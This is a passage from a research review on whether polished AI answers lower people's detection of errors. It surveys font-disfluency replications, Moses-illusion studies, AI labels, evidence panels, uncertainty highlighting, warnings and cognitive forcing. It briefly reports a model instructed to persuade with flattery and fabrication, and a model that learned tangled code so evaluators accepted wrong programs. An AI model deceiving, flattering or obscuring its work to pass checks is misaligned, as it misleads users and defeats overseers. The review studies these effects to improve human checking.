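*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing polish altogether. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of them. The AI was right about the first four of these for one group and wrong about all four for the other.

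The last question was one the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI always gave the wrong answer to it. Some students discussed each question with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while others saw only a one-line message naming the "correct" answer. Some also learned the true answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the last question.

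| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line verdict, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line verdict, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 17% of students gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it with a one-line verdict. The verdict was too short for good prose to explain this, and prior agreement with the AI's conclusion can't explain it either.

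When students conversed with the AI and got feedback on whether its answers were right, four right answers instead of four wrong ones raised the switching rate by 46 percentage points. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. Most chatbot users are probably more like the students who got no feedback.

But trust in the AI didn't explain all of its influence. Among students who had just seen it get four questions right, a one-line verdict changed the minds of 25%, while a conversation changed the minds of 67%. Polish could account for part of that 42-point gap, but so could the arguments, the chance to ask questions, and deliberate persuasion. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make things up. Across the whole project, flattery was the tactic most associated with success.

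Polish probably matters less when readers know very little. In another of the experiments, students were only 23% confident on the last question and received no feedback. About 89% switched to the AI's answer regardless of its track record, so better prose could not have raised that share much.

What the students knew also affected whether they could tell good advice from bad. On the first question they discussed, which they had answered confidently, the AI changed 84% of the students' minds when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they were least sure of, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

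Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones. People agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The humans' messages were presumably less polished, but their arguments were probably weaker too.

### When AI authorship counts against a text

The people in these experiments received advice while trying to answer a question, but people often trust AI text less when they come across it where they expect a human author. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. It arose because readers assumed that an AI had written the labelled headlines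 entirely, with no human supervision.

Other label studies had similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy of articles about policy, but had only limited effects beyond that. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written. The computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know the source.

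A label changes what readers believe about the author but does not change the style. Style can have the same effect only if readers recognise it without being told and trust the text less because of it.

People don't reliably recognize AI text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, collected 918 ratings of news fragments written by people and by several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, raters judged the AI fragments no more machine-made and no less legitimate than the human ones. GPT-4's fragments seemed the most human, which the researchers call a "fluency trap", but they didn't measure how fluent any of the texts were. The programmers who identified ChatGPT's answers about 81% of the time had an easier task, since they could compare each one with a human answer.

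Weak evidence suggests that readers trust a text less when they suspect its style is AI-generated. Loth and colleagues found a group of "skeptical judges" who tended to rate texts as both machine-generated and fake, but these judges may have been suspicious of everything they read. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some readers complained of a "mechanical" or "unnatural" style, and 144 responses questioned the author's credibility or expertise. But these readers already knew that the author had used AI, which may have led them to look for faults.

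Two comparisons of AI-written and human-written fake news had opposite results. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), people rated the AI-written fake news about 20% less accurate. The paper cites an earlier study in which people found false posts by GPT-3 more accurate than human ones. The AI and human texts probably differed in content as well as style. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, which reviews research on automated news from before ChatGPT, also describes inconsistent findings and mostly small differences.

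Distrust helps readers only if it lowers their belief in wrong claims more than in right ones. The labels lowered belief in true and false headlines alike, which suggests that they made readers more reluctant to believe any headline (a higher c) but had little effect on how well readers told true from false (d′). If a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a reader who dislikes its style and rejects a tenth of each avoids 10 errors but also rejects 90 right answers.

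Distrusting an AI style could help readers where human and AI texts are mixed and the AI texts are wrong more often. This may be roughly true of the scientific preprints in which complex, machine-assisted prose was associated with a lower chance of publication. Distrusting the style doesn't help readers judge the answers of a single chatbot that writes everything the same way.

### An experiment that would isolate polish

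A researcher could take 100 correct chatbot answers and plant one error in half of them. She would then write a polished and a rough version of each answer, with the same claims in the same order. People who didn't know the study's purpose could check that the two versions made the same claims. Each participant would see only one version of each answer, chosen at random.

The two versions should be equally long. Every answer should carry the same label, such as "written by an AI system", because readers might otherwise take the rough ones for human work. Participants should have the same search tools and enough time that slow reading doesn't cut into their checking. The researcher would record what they believed, what they checked, whether they found the error, and any errors they reported in correct answers. These records could then be used to calculate d′ and c for each style.

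She would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers in each style, and more if each participant gave several, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of errors people caught. A second label naming a human author would let her test for automation bias in the same experiment. If polish increased acceptance only under the AI label, the effect would probably come from what people expect of machines.

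Several studies use parts of this design. But Lim and colleagues changed the wording along with the layout, Wu and Aji didn't present the same errors in both good and bad grammar, and the comments that Kaufman and colleagues varied added information.

Park and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of polish, because they varied tone independently of the planted errors and kept length nearly constant. But they tested only one part of polish, and only on moral questions. They could learn more from their existing data by publishing, for each tone, how often people reported errors in sound and in flawed reasoning, which would give d′ and c.

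## Would rougher presentation help people find errors?

Rougher answers might make readers more careful if polish makes them less so. A chatbot could drop its headings, write more casually, leave in some typos or mark its answers as drafts. Most of the support for this idea comes from experiments with hard-to-read fonts, and much of that support disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. In the experiment closest to error detection, people missed fewer errors in a hard-to-read font, but they also gave fewer right answers to a question that contained no error. Plain text looks more promising than hard-to-read text, though there is little evidence for it.

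### How difficulty could make a reader careful

Suppose an AI system's summary of a company's accounts contains a wrong total, and the summary appears in small, pale type. For the type to help a reader find the error, she has to notice that the summary is hard to read, conclude that the accounts are tricky, think harder about them, and spot the wrong total. The theory relies on her mistaking the cause of the difficulty, just as readers may mistake ease of reading for truth. If she blames the type, she has no reason to check the numbers more carefully.

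The best-known evidence comes from a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Adam Alter and colleagues. They gave 40 Princeton students the three original puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Half the students read the puzzles in black 12-point type and solved 1.90 on average. The other half read them in pale grey 10-point italics and solved 2.45. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) report in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* that three bestselling books and more than 130 academic articles cite the experiment.

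### Seventeen experiments with the same puzzles

Meyer and colleagues combined the Princeton data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, three published and 13 new. Across all 7,367 people, participants solved an average of 1.43 puzzles in a normal font and 1.42 in a hard-to-read one. The data rule out a benefit of more than about 0.05 puzzles. Only the original experiment found significantly higher scores with the hard-to-read font.

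One of the three puzzles produced the whole Princeton result. In it, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and students had to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. (The answer is five minutes.) Only four of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with the hard font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half the normal-font group had also solved it, the overall difference could easily have been due to chance. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, the hard-font group did slightly worse.

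One online experiment supplied about 70% of the pooled participants, but the conclusion is the same when every experiment counts equally. Many participants had seen at least one of the puzzles before, which might have hidden an effect, but those who said they had seen none of them averaged 1.17 in both fonts.

Alter and colleagues later proposed that hard fonts help only people of high ability, since others can't solve the puzzles however long they think. Meyer and colleagues tested this in several ways. Yale students averaged 2.16 out of 3 in the normal font and 2.09 in the hard one. In two of the experiments, the researchers told people afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. The 2,145 people who then got all three right were clearly able to solve the puzzles, but their first scores had averaged 2.46 in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard one.

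The data also suggest where the theory fails. In the online experiment, people rated the hard font 3.7 out of 5 for difficulty and the normal one 1.8. They also took slightly longer with the hard font, 53 seconds instead of 50. But earlier experiments by Valerie Thompson and colleagues found that the hard font didn't lower people's confidence in their answers, which suggests that they didn't mistake a hard font for a hard puzzle. Pupils tend to widen during mental effort, but the hard font didn't have this effect. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may have used any extra thought to justify their first answer.

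The pooled result counts heavily against the claim that difficult type makes people think better, but it doesn't directly measure error detection. Finding an error in someone else's solution is easier than solving the puzzle yourself. A person who reads that the ball costs 10 cents only has to notice that the total would be wrong.

### Judging whether an argument is sound

Alter and colleagues also had people judge syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion), which is closer to checking an AI system's reasoning. They again reported an advantage for the hard-to-read font, based on two syllogisms. They excluded four similar ones that showed no such advantage, on the grounds that nearly everyone got them right or nearly everyone got them wrong.

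The result did not replicate in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition* reports an original effect of d = 0.64 and a replication effect of d = −0.03 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.01).

In one experiment, a hard-to-read font made people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014, *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*) gave 76 psychology students 64 arguments each. Half of the arguments were valid, and half of the valid and half of the invalid ones had believable conclusions. "All roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" is an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be of other kinds.

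Trippas and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had disagreed because they used plain accuracy, which mixes sensitivity with response bias. They instead used a measure of sensitivity much like d′, which was 0.92 for students who read the arguments in a clear font and 0.51 for those who read them in pale italic script. If one valid and one invalid argument were picked at random, the valid one would seem stronger 74% of the time in the clear font and 64% in the script. The students' average readiness to call an argument valid and their tendency to favour believable conclusions were about the same in both fonts.

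Students with both high and low scores on an ability test showed lower sensitivity with the script. Perhaps reading it used up attention they needed for the logic. The evidence for a loss is moderate, with 38 people in each group, and the researchers had expected the opposite. Still, the result suggests that difficulty can take effort away from checking instead of adding to it.

### The Moses illusion

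If someone asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, people usually say "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. According to the best-supported explanation, people check whether the question roughly fits what they know, and look closely at the words only if something seems off. Moses fits well enough because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom God commanded to do something involving water. Hardly anyone makes this mistake when the question names Nixon instead.

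Someone reading a mostly correct AI answer is in a similar position. She knows the relevant fact, but the error is close to the truth and nothing about the sentence looks wrong.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether a hard-to-read font would make people notice the error in a question about Moses. They gave 32 students two questions, either in black Arial or in grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. They warned everyone that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, gave an example, and told people to write "can't say" for those. The students first answered a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, and then the one about Moses.

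Fifteen of 17 people answered "two" when the question was in the easy font, compared with eight of 15 in the hard font. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20, according to an exact test.

But people did worse on the sound question in the hard font. In the easy font, 15 of 17 people correctly answered Switzerland, while in the hard font only 8 of 15 did. The others named a different country or said they didn't know. Song and Schwarz point out that extra attention wouldn't make people worse at a sound question. They conclude that the hard font made people less inclined to trust the first answer that came to mind, which helped when that answer was wrong and hurt when it was right.

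Suppose we apply signal detection theory and count any answer other than the obvious one as an objection. Two of 17 people objected to each question in the easy font, and seven of 15 did in the hard font. The hit rate equals the false-alarm rate in both fonts, so d′ is zero in both. Only the criterion changed, with c falling from about 1.19 to 0.08. By this measure, the hard font made people more doubtful in general but no better at telling when the obvious answer was wrong.

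The hard font did better on a stricter measure that counts only "can't say" answers. Six of 15 people wrote "can't say" to the Moses question in the hard font, compared with one of 17 in the easy font, and nobody in either group wrote it for the Switzerland question. General doubt alone wouldn't explain this, so some people seem to have recognised the flaw. Both measures have a weakness, because the sound question was about a different subject from the flawed one. A better control would have asked some people the Moses question with Noah's name instead.

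In a second experiment, 60 students were asked what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, although the man swallowed was Jonah. Fewer students gave the expected answer when the question was in the hard-to-read font. The rise in "can't say" answers, from seven of 30 to 12 of 30, could have been chance, and so could the drop in correct answers about Switzerland.

### Repeating the Moses experiment

Meyer and Frederick put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. The font made almost no difference to how many people missed the error. Their data rule out a reduction of more than about 11 percentage points, far less than the 35-point reduction in the first experiment.

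However, they had not told people to expect flawed questions. A hard-to-read font might help only readers who already suspect a problem, by prompting them to act on a warning they would otherwise forget. An experiment could test this by warning half the people assigned to each font.

Boskovic (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, did include the warning. This was a student project with 52 online participants and has not been peer reviewed. Fewer people fell for the illusion in the hard font, and correct answers about Switzerland were no less common. One of 25 people in the easy font and seven of 26 in the hard font gave any reply that showed they had noticed the mistake, such as a remark that Moses didn't build the ark.

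| | People who missed the error (easy font, hard font) | Correct answers to the sound question (easy font, hard font) |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses, 32 people | 88%, 53% | 88%, 53% |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua, 60 people | 47%, 23% | 63%, 50% |
| Meyer and colleagues, Moses, 539 people | 69%, 66% | Not asked |
| Boskovic, Moses, 52 people | 92%, 69% | 50%, 58% |

The student result is encouraging, but it is small, and Boskovic suggests that the script was strange enough for participants to guess the experiment's purpose. The largest experiment found no effect. A hard font may make forewarned people somewhat less likely to give a thoughtless answer, but it is unclear whether they also get better at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

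Some of the apparent benefit could come from random answering. Meyer and Frederick also repeated an experiment on football betting, in which people tend to back the favourite too often. Over about 12,400 bets, people backed the favourite 61.5% of the time in a normal font and 60.0% in a hard-to-read one. The researchers note that the small drop could come from more careful thought, or from more people choosing at random because the question was annoying to read. People who took longer were less likely to back the favourite, which slightly favours the first explanation.

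Changing the wording may do more than changing the font. In the study that introduced the illusion, by Erickson and Mattson (1981), people gave the expected answer to four flawed questions 52.3% of the time. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that when they moved the wrong name to the front, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether the sentence was true, the figure fell to 26.5%. The drop may not be due to the move alone, since people were also now judging a statement instead of answering a question. Still, this version made the error more prominent without making anything harder to read.

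Slow thinking may not be what people need, either. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people answer such questions twice, first under time pressure while doing another task, then without a time limit. They found that people could avoid the illusion without stopping to think. The resemblance between the wrong word and the right one affected the rushed answers too. By the same logic, a reader of an AI answer might notice a wildly wrong date at once and miss a slightly wrong one, whatever the font.

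People who fell for the illusion were less confident than when they answered sound questions, so they seem to have had some sense that something was wrong but didn't act on it.

### Typos

Typos would be an easy way to roughen an AI answer. They might suggest that the writer was careless about facts too, but they could also distract readers from the facts. In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) ran three studies to test whether a typo or a missing word affects how often people notice a Moses-type error. Their results suggest that the extra mistake distracts people from the error in meaning. The studies found no clear evidence that noticing a typo makes people read more deeply.

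One possible reason is that a reader who has found a typo feels she has done her checking. She may also be busy working out what the sentence should have said. These were short questions rather than AI answers, so the effect might be weaker in a page of text, where the typo and the false claim could be several paragraphs apart.

Typos could also lead readers to rate an answer lower, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers did with bad grammar, while making them worse at finding errors in its content. A developer who measured only how many wrong answers people rejected might then conclude that the typos helped.

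### Memory for text in difficult fonts

A reader who remembers the start of a long answer is more likely to notice if the end contradicts it. Hard-to-read fonts might therefore help indirectly, by improving memory. Berezner and Gorbunova (2023) explain the reasoning in *The presence of images does not moderate the disfluency effect*. Difficulty signals that the material will be hard to learn, so people process it more deeply and remember it better.

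The idea became popular in education after a 2011 study by Diemand-Yauman and colleagues, in which students remembered more, both in the laboratory and in high school classrooms, when material appeared in typefaces such as Comic Sans and Monotype Corsiva. Designers later created Sans Forgetica, a font meant to improve memory, whose slanted letters have gaps that the reader must fill in. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* calls the evidence inconsistent and lists several studies in which Sans Forgetica did not improve memory. In the four experiments of *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, people found the font harder to read than Arial but remembered the text no better, and sometimes worse.

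There may be an exception for people who aren't trying to learn. The first experiment in *Is this going to be on the test*, with 231 people, found that Sans Forgetica improved memory only when participants did not expect a test. People who expect a test presumably study carefully anyway, so the font doesn't help them further. If the same is true of AI answers, making them harder to read would help casual readers more than those already checking for errors. That is a reason to test casual readers separately, though remembering a false claim better doesn't help someone who believes it.

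Difficult presentation can also distort memory. *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* used lists of related words, such as *bed*, *rest* and *dream*, after which many people recall a related word that was never there, such as *sleep*. Harder presentation made these false memories more common but did not change how many words from the lists people remembered. Someone who struggled through an AI answer might similarly remember a plausible claim that was never in it.

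### Sketches and drafts

Designers often show an early idea as a rough sketch because they expect people to criticise a finished-looking drawing less, or to comment on its colours instead of its basic plan. A sketch can be easy to read and still suggest that the work is unfinished and objections are welcome, so the failure of difficult fonts isn't evidence against using sketches.

But people can criticize a rougher version more without getting better at finding its errors. Suppose an architect's kitchen plan has a door that hits the fridge when it opens. If people who see a sketch make twice as many comments as people who see a realistic picture, the extra comments might all be about details that the sketch left out. To test whether the sketch helps, a researcher would have to count how many people noticed the door problem and how many objected to parts of the plan that were fine. Both drawings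 would also need to show the problem equally clearly, since a sketch can leave out the details that reveal it.

For an AI answer, the nearest equivalent is a label such as "draft, not checked". It may encourage objections from people who would otherwise think the matter was settled, and it doesn't make the text harder to read. But if a chatbot put the label on every answer, it might lower people's belief in right and wrong answers alike, as "AI-generated" labels did with headlines. People would also start to ignore it if they kept using the drafts as final versions and nothing went wrong.

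### Plain text compared with difficult text

"Rougher" can mean less decorated or harder to follow, and these may have opposite effects on how well people find errors. For instance, Wen and colleagues' model learned to write tangled programs, and evaluators accepted more of its incorrect programs than they had when its code was neater.

By contrast, people in Lim and colleagues' experiment found far more errors in plain step-by-step text than in solutions that began with a plan. The plain steps gave readers less to read and put each claim where they could check it, while tangled code made every claim harder to check. The layouts also differed in wording, but the result is in the direction the font studies suggest. If a developer wants readers to find errors, removing a decorative summary is more likely to help than adding an obstacle.

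A casual style could help or hinder people in finding errors. It may make an answer sound less authoritative, and so have some of the effect of a less confident tone. But it may also make the answer more likeable, as it did for two of the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study.

### How to test rougher AI answers

The experiment described earlier, with a polished and a rough version of each answer, could show whether polish matters. Choosing a practical remedy requires testing each kind of roughness separately. If a single rough version combines typos, no headings and a casual tone, the harm from one change could cancel out the benefit of another.

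There could be five versions of each answer:

- the chatbot's usual answer
- the same words without headings, bold type or bullet points
- the same words with three typos, none of them in a name, number or key term
- a casual rewrite that makes the same claims in the same order
- the usual answer with a label saying "draft, not checked"

Beucler and colleagues used matched pairs of questions that differed in one term, such as who found the glass slipper that Cinderella left at the ball and the same question about Snow White. AI answers should be paired in the same way, with a correct version and a version containing one planted error, and each participant should see only one version of each answer. This would keep the effect of an easy topic from being mistaken for an effect of style. Some errors should be near misses, such as a date that is off by one year, and others should be gross.

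Participants should point to the error and explain it, because general doubt can make them reject more answers but won't help them mark the right sentence. Explanations in participants' own words also avoid a problem in the students' Moses replication, where only four people used the official "can't say" response but eight showed that they had noticed the mistake.

The planted errors could affect later measurements. Beucler and colleagues cite *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) as showing that people who have read flawed questions do worse on later questions about the same facts. A researcher who wants to know whether participants knew the truth should therefore ask a separate group who haven't seen the errors. Participants should also get a list of the errors when they finish. Bottoms and colleagues also examined whether detection depends on how common errors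 are, so some participants should see one wrong answer in ten instead of one in two. The lower rate is probably closer to everyday use.

Suppose readers of the usual answers flag 50% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, and a rougher version raises the share of wrong answers flagged to 62% without changing the share of right ones, an increase in d′ of about 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with an allowance for comparing four rough versions with the usual one, a researcher would need about 830 judgements of wrong answers and 830 of right ones for each version. If each person judged ten of each, that would take 83 people per version. Because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, it would be safer to double this to 166 per version, or about 830 people across all five versions.

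Anyone testing rougher presentation should also count the people who give up. Meyer and colleagues noticed that hard-to-read fonts seemed to help a little when researchers had approached people in public places, and warned that the least motivated people may have walked away when they saw the difficult text. The remaining group would then do better even if the font didn't help anyone.

Any benefit has to be worth the extra time and the loss of right answers. If roughening slowed people by 6%, as hard fonts did with the puzzles, someone with an hour would get through about 6% fewer answers. If she had been catching 50% of the errors she read, she would need to catch 53% to find as many in that hour. Making readers more doubtful of every answer could do much more harm. If a chatbot is right 90 times out of 100 and a change in style adds 35 percentage points to the rejection of right and wrong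 answers alike, as the hard font did in the first Moses experiment, readers would catch three or four more errors and reject about 31 more right answers. If they checked the doubtful answers instead of rejecting them, they would keep the right ones but have to make about 35 extra checks.

Rougher presentation would also burden some readers more than others. Pale or ornate type may be unreadable for someone with poor eyesight. Typos are hardest on people with dyslexia and those reading in a second language, who may not know whether an odd word is a mistake. A difficult font would not affect blind readers who use screen-reading software, but they often rely on headings to move around a document, so even the plain version could slow their checking. A test that recruited only students with good eyesight would miss most of these effects, so the researcher should include people from all these groups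 and report each group's detection rates and times separately.

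## What else helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Developers can help readers check an answer without changing its style. Flagging particular claims can make readers much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only if the flagged claims are actually wrong. A display of supporting evidence worked very well in an experiment where it was always right, but the real scoring system behind it performed close to chance. General warnings have sometimes helped a little. Making people think before they see an AI's suggestion helps them resist wrong advice, though they also seem to reject slightly more of the right advice. In the largest study, people with AI assistance corrected fewer of a model's errors than people without it.

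### A display of supporting evidence

Zhang and colleagues gave 81 people three short summaries each, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were true. Others contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, but kept the same scholarly tone. Each participant saw one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing a verdict, a count of verified claims and the names of sources. They rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

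The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen true summary would get a higher rating than a fabricated one, assuming the ratings follow bell curves.

| | Fabricated | True | Gap | True rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | 44% |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 | 68% |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 | 90% |

With no signal, readers did not distinguish fabricated summaries from true ones (p = .43). The panel raised ratings of true summaries and lowered ratings of fabricated ones, so it did more than make readers warier.

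The result for the banner is less convincing because the topics differed. With no signal, the true summary was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha. With the banner, it was the other way round. If people rated summaries about quantum computing 1.08 points lower than the others, and true summaries 0.58 points higher than false ones whatever the signal, the gap between true and false would be −0.50 with no signal and +1.66 with the banner, as observed. The banner may therefore not have helped at all, and people could have told true from false slightly even with no signal. But the same two effects would give the panel a gap of about zero, so they can't explain its gap of 4.15.

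The panel was always right because the researchers set it by hand, to test the display separately from the software that would run it. They call the result an upper bound. Participants may have believed the verdict without considering the sources. If so, a wrong verdict could mislead them as much as a right one helped them.

The real system splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each one. It then calculates:

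score = (1 − P) × tanh[⅕ × Σ over claims (Σ over sources: reputation × match³)^1.2]

P is the share of contradictory pairs among five answers to the same question. Reputation runs from 0.1 for sites such as Reddit to 1 for sites such as Wikipedia. Match is the share of the claim's capitalised words that appear in the search result. Tanh keeps the score below 1.

This formula adds up support without subtracting anything for unsupported claims. If P is zero, an answer with five claims, each backed by three reputable sources that match fully, scores 0.999, and adding five invented claims with no sources doesn't change the score. The formula also matches words rather than meaning. The claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would count as fully supported by a search result explaining that the capital is Canberra, not Sydney.

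Zhang and colleagues ran a technical check on 200 GPT-4o mini answers, in which a right answer outscored a wrong one only 53.5% of the time (AUC 0.535, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64). The panel shows how much readers could gain from accurate information about each answer, but the researchers don't yet have a reliable way to produce that information.

### Highlighting uncertain words and code

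Highlighting can direct a reader to a single word. The simplest method marks tokens the model gave a low probability, but an improbable token isn't necessarily wrong. A programmer could give a new function dozens of sensible names, so any one of them is improbable. The method can also miss errors, because the model may give a popular misconception a high probability.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared highlighting improbable tokens with highlighting the code a person is likely to need to change. They first had six programmers per task correct code from OpenAI's Codex model, and recorded which tokens the programmers edited. Thirty other programmers then worked on three of the same tasks. Each did one task with no highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of the six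 earlier programmers had edited. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

In one task, code meant to convert a number to base 7 added an extra "0" to every result. The highlights from earlier edits marked only that "0", while the probability highlights marked words such as "if", "else" and "return", which were correct.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens people had edited |
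|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. When tokens that earlier programmers had edited were highlighted, participants edited or removed 65% of them, compared with 46% when the same tokens weren't highlighted. Highlighting improbable tokens made almost no difference (26% with highlighting, 23% without).

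This test favoured edit-based highlights, because the data came from people correcting the same code. A practical tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of programmers' edits. But people edit only the errors they notice, so the tool could fail to highlight the errors that are hardest to see. In the base 7 task, deleting the "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted code with that fault. The rate was similar in the other groups, but these three finished sooner on average, perhaps because they relied on the highlights to show everything that needed fixing.

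Highlighting text has similar problems. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four. The version that shaded less probable words a darker red increased agreement with the AI. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer didn't increase agreement, but it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

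Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested uncertainty scores on 17 models and found that those based on single tokens flagged too much correct text. Methods that used context did better but were still far from reliable. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain phrases, warns that a reader who sees a few marked phrases may assume that someone has checked the rest, including any false claim the model repeats every time.

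### General warnings

Chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and most users already know this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of AI errors. Many also said they checked AI output, for example against other websites, though a survey can't show how often or how well they check.

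In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a general warning raised detection of minor fabrications from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%, while ratings of genuine text did not fall. This suggests that the warning did more than change response bias. If false alarms really stayed the same, d′ rose by about 0.2. The warning presumably led people to read more closely, which was enough to reveal some of the errors.

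Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got mixed results when they gave 400 people logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and questions about how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. A quarter of the conditions used plain advice, and the others added a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, or gave guidance without stating the answer.

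The researchers measured whether people followed the advice when it was better than their own answer and ignored it when it was worse. The three changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but in most cases they also reduced reliance on good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the LSAT questions. This may be because a careful reader can find a flaw in an argument but can't count beans hidden inside a jar. Highlighting had the least effect of the three, and people liked it less.

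Lower trust is a poor measure of whether a warning works. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and others in which warnings reduced people's trust in an AI system overall but did not stop them from relying on particular misleading articles.

### Making people answer first or wait

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that a person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing and traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose.

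*To Trust or to Think* tested three forcing methods with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing methods, others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The three methods did about equally well, so the table combines them.

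| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the averages imply that people accepted about 72% of its right suggestions when they saw them immediately and 67% with forcing. By that rough calculation, forcing made people readier to object (c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2) and somewhat better at choosing when to object (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5).

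Participants also had to choose the best replacement for the ingredient. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success at the whole task from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Forcing may therefore be less helpful to readers who are less inclined to check.

It is less clear how well these methods work with chatbots. Many participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment still relied on bad advice after answering first, though the experiment can't isolate the effect of answering first because everyone did so. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiment also answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer after talking to the AI. Guidance that didn't state the answer made Bo and colleagues' participants better at keeping their own correct answers, but they took significantly longer to use it.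 A delay might add little waiting where a system already needs time for its own checks. Zhang and colleagues' scoring system took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, compared with the 30-second wait in the meal experiment.

Asking people for a verdict on each AI judgement also prompts them to check, but they may not act on what they find. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

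### Help from another AI system

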